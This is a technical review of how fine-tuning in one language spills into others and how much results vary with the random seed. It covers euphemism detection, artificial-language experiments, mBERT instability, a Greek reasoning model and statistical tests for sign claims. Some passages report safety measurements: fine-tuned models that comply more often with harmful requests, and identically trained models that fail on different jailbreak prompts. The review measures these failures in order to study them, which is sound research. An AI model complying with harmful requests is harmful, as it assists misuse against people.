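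Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead interpret the two results as showing that broad groups are stable across models, with Romance languages gaining more than Hindi and Bengali, while the order within each group varies. Under either interpretation, a developer has to test a particular model to find out whether Spanish or Italian will gain more.

The effect depends on direction much more between tests than between languages. Within the same language, training on the other three tests raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.55 to 3.09 points, while training on Global-MMLU changed the other scores by no more than 0.14. Training on TruthfulQA raised HellaSwag scores by 1.24 points, but training on HellaSwag lowered TruthfulQA scores by 0.15. These results show how easily two directions can differ when the training data and the measure are of different kinds, although they are not examples of cross-lingual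 spill.

### Euphemisms in English and Turkish

In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026) tested both directions for one pair of languages and found that the result depends on which words the model learned from. They trained the model, XLM-R, to decide whether a phrase is euphemistic in context. For example, "disabled" is a euphemism in "a disabled veteran" but not in "the firewall is disabled".

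They divided the phrases into a shared set and an unshared set. A shared phrase has a counterpart in the other language that softens the same taboo subject, as English "pass away" and Turkish "vefat etmek" do for death. An unshared phrase, such as "the birds and the bees", has no such counterpart. They fine-tuned XLM-R on one set in one language and tested it on both sets in the other.

The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of euphemisms the model finds with the share of its euphemism labels that are correct. The difference from the baseline is in brackets.

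| Phrases in training → phrases in the test | English to Turkish | Turkish to English |
|---|---|---|
| Shared → shared | 0.68 (−0.04) | 0.64 (−0.07) |
| Shared → unshared | 0.70 (+0.02) | 0.58 (−0.03) |
| Unshared → shared | 0.52 (−0.20) | 0.66 (−0.05) |
| Unshared → unshared | 0.56 (−0.12) | 0.60 (−0.01) |

Biyik and colleagues conclude that transfer works better from English to Turkish, perhaps because XLM-R's original training included more English text. The first two rows support this, but the last two show the opposite. Across all four rows, the score averages 0.085 below the baseline from English to Turkish and 0.04 below it from Turkish to English. Results varied widely for models trained on the unshared English phrases, so the two large drops are the least reliable figures in the table.

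The baseline is a simple classifier that Biyik and colleagues trained on XLM-R's internal representations without changing the model's own weights, apparently with labelled examples in the test language. A Turkish score below this baseline after English fine-tuning may only show that labelled Turkish examples are more useful for this task than English ones, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuning damaged the model's Turkish.

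The balance of labels also complicates the comparison. Biyik and colleagues emphasise that English-trained models reached an F1 of 0.90 on unshared Turkish phrases about employment, while Turkish-trained models reached only 0.36 on the same category in English. But the Turkish set has just 45 examples of two phrases, 82% of those examples are euphemistic, and the English-trained models tended to label phrases as euphemisms. If F1 refers to the euphemistic class, a program that labelled everything a euphemism would also score 0.90. On the shared employment phrases, of which 44% are euphemistic, the English-trained models scored only 0.48. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that label balance explains part of the pattern.

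### Two languages that are equal by design

Real languages differ in so many ways that the cause of an asymmetry is hard to isolate. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, avoided this problem by training small models on two artificial languages with no words in common. Both languages describe the same arithmetic on the numbers from 0 to 112. In the simplest version, the model reads two numbers and predicts their sum modulo 113, so counting starts again at 0 after 112.

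The model learns both languages in a single run, but no example mixes them. It therefore never sees that a certain word in language A and a certain word in language B both mean 5. Riemenschneider and Frank asked whether the arithmetic alone determines which words correspond. For addition, it does not. One can replace every number x in the questions by kx + δ and every answer x by kx + 2δ, and all the sums remain correct:

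(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

There are 112 possible values of k and 113 of δ, so addition permits 12,656 such relabellings. Subtraction cancels δ in the answers, which fixes the meaning of 0 but not of any other number. If the model also has to pick the larger of two numbers, only one labelling works, so the meaning of every number is fixed. The "symmetry" in the paper's title refers to these relabellings, not to the two directions of transfer.

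Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models from different random starts in each condition. The cosine similarity between the models' internal representations of the same answer in the two languages was 0.015 after training on addition alone and 0.843 after training on addition and the larger-number task. In later tests, skills learned in one language carried over to the other much better when they involved answers whose meaning the tasks had fixed. Spill can thus depend on the content as well as the languages, because a single model may carry over what it has learned about 0 but not about 5.

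In this design, the two languages have the same number of words and the same arithmetic problems, so swapping their names changes nothing about the experiment. If fine-tuning also uses equivalent data and settings, the average spill over random starts must be the same from A to B as from B to A, regardless of the optimiser or the number of training steps. A single model can still have unequal spill because the words of the two languages start with different random values, so an asymmetry in one run is not enough to show that the languages differ in their roles.

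### Relatedness, starting scores and answer format

Researchers may try to explain asymmetric results by how the languages are related. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did find that spill was larger between languages with similar syntax. The rank correlation with spill was −0.61 for syntactic distance, −0.21 for phonological distance (differences in sound patterns), and −0.16 for differences in the languages' inventories of sounds, which was not significant.

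Distance can't explain why the effect depends on direction, however, because it is the same from Portuguese to Spanish as from Spanish to Portuguese. It can help explain why one source affects some targets more than others, though there are exceptions. Bengali was the best donor for Hindi, to which it is related, but the best donor for Bengali was English, with 0.91 points against 0.67 from Hindi.

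Gains may instead depend on how poorly the model starts in the target language and on whether training teaches it the answer format. A model that often answers in the wrong format can easily raise its score by learning the right one, and data in almost any language can teach it that. This could explain why the two directions differ, because the model's starting scores can differ between the two languages, while the distance between them is the same in both directions.

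The tool-use results fit both explanations. Italian and French are closer to Spanish than Dutch is, and they also started 13 to 16 points lower than Dutch. After fine-tuning, all three scored between 53% and 63%. Three target languages are too few to show whether Dutch gained nothing because it is Germanic or because the model was already better at it. The skill is largely a matter of format, since the model had to copy the user's language into the right fields.

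The results for eleven languages fit less well with an explanation based on starting scores alone. Bengali and Hindi gained least, although they are probably among the languages these models handle worst. A model may need some competence in a language before what it learns about format can raise its score there. If so, it would gain most in languages where it understands the questions but answers them badly.

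Answer format may still account for part of the gains on particular tests. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained the models on the full text of questions and correct answers for TruthfulQA, but only to produce the letter of the right option for the other tests. They suggest that this may be one reason TruthfulQA was the strongest donor to other tests. But learning to answer with a letter cannot fully explain the large gains on Global-MMLU. Training on TruthfulQA, without option letters, raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.71 points, nearly as much as the 3.09 points from training on ARC-Challenge with them.

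## How much results change when only the random seed changes

Many of the differences that Dymkiewicz and colleagues found between directions are smaller than half a point, so a small change between runs could reverse them. Several studies have measured how much scores change between runs, some in languages the model was not trained on and others only in the training language.

### What a seed controls

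In LoRA fine-tuning, the seed usually sets the starting values of matrix A and the order of the training examples. Matrix B normally starts at zero, so the product BA is also zero and the model's answers before training are the same for every seed. All runs therefore start from the same score, and the change in score varies across seeds as much as the final score does. The first training step changes only B, because changing A has no effect while B is zero. The random values in A therefore determine the directions in which the weights can first move.

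The seed controls different things in different experiments. Many older models need a new output layer for each task, and the seed sets its starting values. *Parameter-Efficient Finetuning for Robust Continual Multilingual Learning* (Badola, Dave and Talukdar, 2022) also used the seed to choose the examples in each training set, so its results include the effect of different data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used the fine-tuning seed only to set the order of the examples.

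A fixed seed does not guarantee an identical model, because calculations on graphics processors can round differently each time. Chang and colleagues repeated the original training of a model with 1 billion weights, using the same seed on their own hardware, and then gave the copies the same safety training. The harmful requests that the copies failed to refuse overlapped with the original's only slightly more than if the seeds had been different. Rounding may matter less in fine-tuning, which is much shorter than the original training.

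Two test results can also differ for reasons unrelated to training.

| Source of variation | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|
| Seed | Train again with a new seed and test without random sampling |
| Sampling at generation | Test the same trained model again |
| Choice of test items | Compare scores on different sets of items |
| Judge error | Have another judge or a person label the same replies |

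A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token when it generates text. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same reply each time. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often.

Test scores depend partly on which questions are chosen, since any test is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked. If all runs are tested on the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score and does not show up in the spread across seeds. Judges can make consistent errors as well as random ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark and grading program.

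Testing one model many times does not replace training several with different seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points across seeds and 2 points from sampling at generation. If the two are independent, a single result has a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points. Averaging ten tests of the same model reduces this only to √(4² + 2²/10) ≈ 4.0 points, because all ten tests share one seed.

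### Stable in English, unstable in other languages

Researchers noticed the problem in multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early model with 110 million weights. Four papers reported results from fine-tuning it on the same English news articles, from the MLDoc dataset, to sort articles by topic. Their English accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but their Japanese accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%.

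In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT ten times with different seeds. They saved many checkpoints in each run and kept the one with the best accuracy on the English development set (examples held back from training).

| MLDoc accuracy over ten runs | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (development set) | 96.8% | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| Spanish | 77.7% | 82.3% | 4.6 |
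| Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 7.1 |
| French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 |

Accuracy varied by more than 2.5 points in all seven target languages. Keung and colleagues repeated this with XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. English development accuracy again stayed within 0.9 points. The range exceeded 2.5 points in seven of the 14 other languages according to the paper's text, but eight according to its table. Thai had the widest range, at 4.3 points.

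The test sets had 4,000 to 5,000 examples, so a difference of 2.5 points would be statistically significant on a standard test. Two runs of the same recipe would therefore often differ significantly. Such a result supports a claim about the two checkpoints, but not about the recipe.

Within a single run, Spanish and Japanese accuracy also moved by several points from one checkpoint to the next after English accuracy had levelled off. Keung and colleagues took pairs of checkpoints whose target accuracy differed by at least half a point and checked whether English development accuracy had changed in the same direction. It had in only 42% of pairs for Japanese on MLDoc and 35% for Turkish on XNLI, so English accuracy and accuracy in these languages more often moved in opposite directions. They attribute this to mBERT forgetting some of its multilingual knowledge while it trains on English alone.

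Part of the spread between runs therefore comes from when each run stopped. Keung and colleagues recommend also reporting the score of the checkpoint that does best on target-language development data. That score gives an upper bound on what English training can achieve, but it would be a poor estimate of spill, because picking the best checkpoint for each target language raises every result.

All ten runs did much better than guessing in every language, so changing the seed changed the size of the transfer but not its sign. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured an average spill of only 1.25 points in newer models. If those models varied between seeds as much as mBERT did, a single run would often give the wrong sign.

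### Why source data leaves the target score open

Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, set out to explain why target scores vary so much more than source scores. Earlier explanations, including forgetting, small datasets and a faulty version of the Adam optimiser, can account for unstable fine-tuning but not for why the source scores stay close together.

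Their answer is that the training problem is underspecified. Many settings of the weights solve the task equally well in the source language, but only a few of these also solve it well in the target language, and nothing in the source data makes training more likely to reach those few.

A model with two weights shows how this can affect the sign of spill. Let the English loss be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and the Hindi loss (w₁ − w₂ − 2)². Take an extreme case in which LoRA's random starting values allow one run to change only the first weight and another run to change only the second:

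| | Weights (w₁, w₂) | English loss | Hindi loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| After a run that changes only w₁ | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After a run that changes only w₂ | (0, 2) | 0 | 16 |

Both runs learn English perfectly, but one also solves Hindi while the other greatly increases its Hindi loss. Plain gradient descent on both weights would end at (1, 1) and leave the Hindi loss at 4, because the English and Hindi gradients are at right angles at the start. The seed matters most for the sign of the effect on Hindi when, as here, the average effect is small compared with the differences between runs.

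To test the idea on real models, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and a larger model, XLM-R, on four tasks, such as XNLI and labelling parts of speech. The source language was English or Arabic, and there were eight target languages in all. For each pair of languages they trained one model on source data only and another on data in both languages, from the same starting weights. Then they mixed the two sets of weights:

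θ(α) = α · θ_both + (1 − α) · θ_source

At α = 0 this is the source-only model, and at α = 1 it is the bilingual model. Values in between give models on the straight line between them. If the two models had solved the source task in unrelated ways, the intermediate models would probably have done worse on it than either.

Source performance stayed almost level along the line from the source-only model to the bilingual one, while target performance rose smoothly. Moving the weights in this direction therefore greatly improves performance on the target language and barely affects the source, so source data doesn't push the weights that way during training.

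Wu and colleagues also trained a model on target data only, so they could map performance on a plane through all three models. The source-only model lay in a flat region for the source language but on a slope for the target language, so small changes to its weights made little difference to source performance but had a large effect on target performance. The slope was gentler in XLM-R than in mBERT, which suggests that stronger models may vary less between seeds.

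This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't fully confirm it, because the line leads towards a model trained on target data, and models trained with different seeds may differ in other directions. Wu and colleagues used three seeds per setting and found that target scores varied more than source scores. They did not study models that write free text, so the explanation is less certain for refusals or opinions.

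### A new seed changes which languages gain most

Badola and colleagues studied a related situation, in which a company updates a multilingual model with new data in one language. They trained mBERT on a task in all six or seven of the task's languages, then continued training in just one. On average, only about a third of the languages improved, including the one in the update.

Each repeat of the experiment used a different seed and ranked the languages from the largest gain to the largest loss. The difference between two rankings is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. A new seed changed the ranking by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 edits on the three tasks with six languages, and by 4 on the task with seven. Replacing mBERT with XLM-R changed it by 3.3 to 4.6, so a new seed reordered the languages about as much as a different model did.

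These are large distances. If the language of the update always gained most and the other five came in random order, two rankings would differ by at most 4 edits on average. The results for six languages are close to that limit, so they show little sign of a stable order among the other five.

This experiment covers languages other than the one in the latest training data, but the model had already trained on the task in all of them. The new seed also selected different examples, so some of the reordering may come from the data. A ranking also ignores the size of the changes, so two languages with almost the same change can easily swap places. Even so, a ranking from one run is a poor basis for saying, for example, that Hindi training helps Tamil more than it helps Japanese.

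### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

The remaining studies measured variation across seeds only in the training language, so they do not measure spill. They show that results from newer and much larger models can also vary with the seed.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 36 billion weights for each token. They trained it with LoRA on about 59,000 Greek problems with worked reasoning, then tested it on 1,000 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic.

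They spent weeks improving the training data and comparing the scores before they trained one configuration three times with different seeds.

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Replies without the requested answer line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three models answered the same questions at temperature zero, so the difference comes from training. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos regenerated another model's 5,156 replies at this setting, every reply was identical to the original.

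The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. For example, choosing the best-structured reasoning examples instead of random ones had changed the score by only 0.5 points. They had assumed that training the same recipe twice would give the same score, and they withdrew or corrected five conclusions they had already written down. Papers usually quote a sampling error, about 3.4 points for a test of this size, but it covers only the choice of questions, not the variation between runs.

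The seed spread is uncertain. The standard deviation over the three runs is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7. Two runs scored about 76 and one scored much lower, so the recipe may produce an occasional bad run rather than an even spread. Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually sensitive to the seed, because it can affect which parts of the model receive training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not test an ordinary model for comparison.

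One effect on accuracy held up when they pooled 15 training runs. Six models that trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine that then continued on a mixture with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 0.08% of cases. However, the two groups also used different versions of the dataset. Comparing only runs that used the same version raises this probability to 12.5%, partly because few such runs exist. (A single pair of runs would not have been enough, and by the paper's own calculation a gap of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per recipe.)

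### Why the language of reasoning stayed the same

The average score fell by 7.5 points between the first two runs, nearly all of it because of the logic questions. In these, the model labels statements as true, false or unknown, and the logic score is the average accuracy over the three classes. In one comparison of seeds, the share of true statements that the model labelled correctly fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had shifted from answering "true" to answering "unknown". Accuracy on the other two classes did not change. A fall of that size in one class lowers the logic score by about 22 points, close to the 21-point drop in the table.

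Accuracy can therefore change sharply even when the model's knowledge changes little. If the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers to many questions, a small general shift toward one of them changes many replies at once.

The choice of reasoning language was far from evenly balanced. Every Greek problem in the reasoning data came with Greek reasoning, so all these examples pushed the model in the same direction. If the model's tendency towards a behaviour follows a bell curve, the same shift changes a rate near 50% much more than a rate near 100%. For example, a seed that lowers the tendency by half a standard deviation would cut a 50% rate to 31%, but a 99.9% rate only to 99.5%. This explanation is plausible for the Greek model, though no experiment has tested it directly.

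A score at its maximum has little room to vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. The reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long in the three runs, a range of 20. It was about 1,010 words long in the original model, so the effect of training was more than 40 times the range between seeds. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Average accuracy was 77.2 before training and fell in all three runs, but by 1.0, 8.5 and 0.8 points.

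Other behaviours were less stable than accuracy. The share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds. Even a simple formatting habit can vary this much, so a spill experiment has to measure the spread separately for each behaviour.

These results also limit what the stable English accuracy in the mBERT studies shows about the source language. Those studies trained and tested on the same kind of examples and used English accuracy to choose which checkpoint to keep. The Greek training data, however, was mostly worked reasoning, while the test scored final answers on public benchmarks. Underspecification could therefore affect the training language too when the training data does not determine the tested behaviour.

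### When the reasoning language becomes locked

Before training, Qwen reasoned in English on all 1,000 Greek questions when told to. After training on Greek reasoning alone, it followed that instruction on none of them and reasoned in Greek on 98.7%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this a language lock and attribute it to training in only one output language.

The model could still reason in English, and it did so 99.3% of the time when the question was in English. This shows that the new habit did not carry over from Greek questions to English ones. The lock affected how the model responded to an explicit instruction, so a test of its default behaviour would have missed it.

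To remove the lock, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained new models on pairs of each Greek problem and its English original, each with reasoning in its own language. The models still reasoned in the language of the question, but they differed greatly in how well they obeyed the instruction to reason in English.

| Model family | Obeyed after Greek-only reasoning training | Obeyed after training on matched pairs |
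|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gpt-OSS | 95% | 62.5% |
| Nemotron (two versions) | – | 0% |

Adding English examples partly unlocked Qwen but did not unlock Nemotron. Gpt-OSS was never locked, and it followed instructions less often after training on the matched pairs than after training on Greek reasoning alone. Training in one output language can therefore lock a model, but does not always do so, and adding English examples is not a reliable fix.

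Each of these figures comes from a single run. The gap between 0% and 95% is probably too large to be caused by the seed alone, but the gap between 44.8% and 62.5% might be, since the rate of following the answer format varied by 38 points between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not measure how much the rate of following the language instruction varies between seeds.

### Seeds and refusals

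Refusal rates also vary between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless English datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They tested the models on the English version of SORRY-Bench, which Hawkins and colleagues also used.

Fine-tuning substantially raised compliance with harmful requests in every combination, but the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, Llama complied with 73% of requests in one run and 82% in another.

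This 9-point range includes variation from sampling, because the models generated replies at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a compliance rate near 78%, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five results would span less than 5 points on average. The rest could come from the seed, though this was the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times and found that the results varied more after fine-tuning than before.

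Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models always complied more at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. But the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so a researcher with only one model might have concluded that the higher temperature made it safer.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on the same questions with its own answers instead of the dataset's. Compliance rose much less, and on one dataset it fell at first. Most of the harm therefore came from something new in the dataset's answers, such as their content or format, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

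The 9-point range across five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, which gives a rough standard error of 2.2 points for the three-seed averages that Hawkins and colleagues report. By that measure, Llama-3.2-1B's spill into English (15 points from Portuguese and 16 from Hindi) is clearly positive, but the difference between the two source languages could easily be noise. The 6.6-point spill from Portuguese to English in Gemma-3-1B would be three standard errors from zero, but only one and a half if compliance varies twice as much in the target language as in the training language.

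An overall rate can also hide changes in individual answers. Two models that each comply with 40% of requests may comply with the same ones or with completely different ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore measures the variance of the overall score separately from consistency, which is how much models fine-tuned with different seeds agree on the same inputs.

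Chang and colleagues took models originally trained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds for each dataset, and gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models. They then compared how often each model failed to refuse each harmful prompt.

| What differs between two models | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training only | 0.984 |
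| Seed of the original training | 0.811 |
| Seed and data of the original training | 0.779 |

A new seed in safety training barely changed which prompts caused failures, but it changed how often the models failed overall. The seed accounted for 19% of the variance in the overall failure rate, compared with 32% for differences between original training runs on the same data and 49% for the data itself. Both results can be true because the correlation between two models' failure rates across prompts stays high if one model fails somewhat more often on every prompt. The shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the safety-training seed is 11% to 37%.

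These results limit what a spill experiment can establish by repeating only the fine-tuning, although they do not compare languages. Most researchers start from a single published model and cannot afford to repeat its original training. If a dozen fine-tuning runs all show that English training weakens Hindi refusals, they support a claim about the effect of that fine-tuning recipe on this starting model. Another model with the same architecture and original training data might respond differently.

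## How many seeds a claim about the sign needs

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model once on English data, finds that its Hindi refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, and writes that English fine-tuning weakens Hindi refusals. The objection to this sentence has four premises:

- The sentence is a recipe claim, so it is about the average over seeds.
- Runs of the same recipe give different results.
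- A single run gives no estimate of how much they differ.
- Testing the model on more prompts does not reduce the differences between runs.

If all four premises are true, the researcher cannot tell whether the recipe or the seed caused the fall. But each premise has exceptions, and in some of them one run is enough.

### Recipe claims and checkpoint claims

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. Most findings about the language model BERT came from a single artifact, so Sellam and colleagues repeated BERT's original training 25 times with different seeds and published all 25 models. They summarise a procedure by its average performance over seeds, as S does for spill.

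A claim about one checkpoint needs only one run, provided there are enough prompts to measure the change accurately. A company that retrains its model with a new seed has a new checkpoint and has to test again.

### What a single run leaves unknown

Calculating a standard deviation takes at least two runs. Researchers with one run often report a margin of error calculated from the test items instead, which can be badly misleading.

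Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a vision-language model to pick the one true statement about an image from three. With their original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%. The 95% interval for the change, calculated over test items, excluded zero (−2.0 to −0.1 points).

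They then retrained the model with three new seeds. The average error rate was 3.97% with 2,000 examples and 4.03% with 2,348, so the improvement disappeared. Going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error rate by −1.4 points with the original seed and by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 with the new ones. A 95% interval from these four differences runs from about −1.6 to 1.0 points.

A researcher can sometimes borrow an estimate of the seed spread from a similar experiment. If the spread is 4 points and results follow a bell curve, a change of more than 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points in a single run would be significant, but a 3-point fall would not. The borrowed estimate may be wrong, though, because the spread can be very different for another model, language or behaviour.

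### Why more prompts do not replace more seeds

Suppose n runs all answer the same m prompts. The change that run i shows on prompt j has four parts:

change = S + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the amount by which run i differs from the average run on all prompts, and bⱼ is the amount by which prompt j differs from the average prompt in all runs. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, includes the random sampling of replies. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average change is

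σ²_seed/n + σ²_prompt/m + σ²_rest/(n·m)

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding part. Only the number of seeds reduces the first term. With one seed and unlimited prompts, the other terms vanish but the full seed variance remains.

As an invented example, let the standard deviations be 4 points for seeds, 30 for prompts and 40 for the rest. (The last two are large because a single prompt usually changes by 0 or 100 points.)

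| Design | Replies to judge | Standard error of a recipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 440 prompts | 440 | 4.7 points |
| 1 seed, 4,400 prompts | 4,400 | 4.1 points |
| 10 seeds, 440 prompts | 4,400 | 2.0 points |

Using ten times as many seeds cuts the standard error by more than half, whereas the same increase in prompts barely reduces it. For a claim about a single checkpoint, the run is fixed, so the standard error has no seed term. In that case, going from 440 to 4,400 prompts cuts it from 2.4 to 0.8 points.

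*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to coding tests, but its repeats are new replies from the same model, not new training runs. Repeats cannot remove the uncertainty due to the choice of problems, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Similarly, adding prompts to a spill experiment cannot remove the uncertainty due to the random seed.

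Direct comparisons suggest that the seed term can be large. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test for three runs of one training method. Retesting a single trained model typically changed its score by about 0.006. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts vision-language models from a few examples, the standard deviation over training seeds was 12–43% of the mean score, compared with at most 5% for repeated tests of one model.

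### When the spread between runs is not real

Adding prompts does reduce the part of the spread between runs that comes from the limited size of the test. In the example above, the runs would appear to have a spread of √(4² + 40²/440) = 4.4 points, although their true spread is 4. If the true spread were zero, all the apparent differences between runs would shrink as the researchers added prompts.

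Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that some kinds of training come close to this. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, and its accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. He estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. A seed that did well on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half.

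The true spread varied more in fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and estimated a true spread of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The spread also grew when test images differed from the training images. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, had a true spread of 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on sketches.

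Text in another language also differs from the training data, so spill experiments are likely to show real differences between seeds. The mBERT results support this. With at least 4,000 test examples, independent errors alone would make ten runs span no more than about 2.4 points on average, but accuracy in French spanned 15 points.

### How often one run shows the wrong sign

If the results of runs follow a bell curve with mean S and standard deviation σ, the chance that the average of n runs has the wrong sign is

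Φ(−√n · |S|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This assumes that there are enough prompts for test noise to be negligible.

| True effect | Wrong sign with 1 seed | With 3 seeds | With 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seed spreads | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| 1 seed spread | 16% | 4% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 seed spreads | 2% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

If the seed spread is 4 points, a true effect of 2 points will appear with the wrong sign in almost a third of single runs. Running more seeds makes a claim about the recipe safer without making individual models more predictable. If the true effect equals one seed spread, 16% of future models will still change in the opposite direction, even when the researchers know S exactly.

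A significant result can still have the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) discusses the chance of this, called Type-S error. It depends on power, the chance that an experiment detects a true effect. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) calculates that at a power of 6%, about a fifth of significant results have the wrong sign. Above a power of about 30%, the problem is negligible, though significant results still tend to exaggerate the effect.

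### The sign test and the t-interval

The simplest test of a sign is the sign test, which counts how many runs went up and how many went down. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the chance that all n runs rise or all n fall is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is the test's two-sided p-value for a unanimous result. When all the runs agree, significance at the 5% level takes at least six seeds.

A t-interval also uses the size of the changes. If x̄ is the average change over n runs and s is their sample standard deviation, the 95% interval is

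x̄ ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.26 for ten. It is larger for small samples because a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

| Seeds | Sign test: p-value if all agree | t-interval: average change needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 sample standard deviations |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.72 |

The two tests can disagree. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with five seeds to strengthen a grammatical preference. The preference score rose by 0.76, 0.68, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.66. The t-interval, from 0.64 to 0.82, is far from zero, but the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, as it would for any five changes with the same sign. In the control condition, the changes were +0.05, +0.01, +0.06, −0.02 and +0.04. The t-interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so the sign is unresolved.

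Both tests require independent runs. With only a few runs, the t-interval also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve. The sign test doesn't, but it ignores the size of the changes, so it often misses real effects. If the true effect equals one seed spread, six runs all have the right sign only 35% of the time, while the t-interval from six runs excludes zero about half the time. If one run has the opposite sign, the sign test needs at least nine seeds to reach significance (p = 0.039 with nine).

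A permutation test is a compromise between the two. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses one to compare training methods with matched seeds. The test flips the signs of the differences in every combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. It assumes the differences would be symmetric about zero if there were no effect. With five seeds there are only 32 combinations, so its p-value cannot fall below 2/32 = 0.0625 either.

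A large test set does not remove this limit. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out, its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. A researcher who treats each prompt as a separate observation in a t-test ignores the fact that all the answers from one run share the same training seed.

### Occasional failed runs

A bell curve poorly describes the results of a recipe that usually works but sometimes fails badly. For example, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) concludes that when Llama-2 is fine-tuned with wrong labels on 40% of the training examples, the seed alone can determine whether the model copes with the errors or collapses.

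The Greek model's accuracy fell by 1.0, 8.5 and 0.8 points in its three runs. Although accuracy fell in all three, the t-interval for the average change runs from −14.3 to 7.5 points, so it doesn't establish that training lowers accuracy. If accuracy had fallen by only 1.2 points in the second run, the interval would be −1.5 to −0.5, which excludes zero. The larger fall weakens the statistical evidence because it raises the estimated spread more than it moves the average.

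Failures are more dangerous when none occur in the sample. Suppose a recipe raises the Hindi score by about 2 points in five runs out of six and lowers it by 13 in the other. The true average effect is (5 × 2 − 13)/6 = −0.5 points. Yet about a third of six-seed experiments would contain no failed run, and both tests would then indicate a positive effect.

In this example, the sign test correctly shows that most runs go up, but S is an average and is negative. Researchers should therefore specify whether their claim is about the average or the typical run. They also need enough runs to see failures. If one run in three fails, a set of three runs will contain no failures about 30% of the time. If one in ten fails, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

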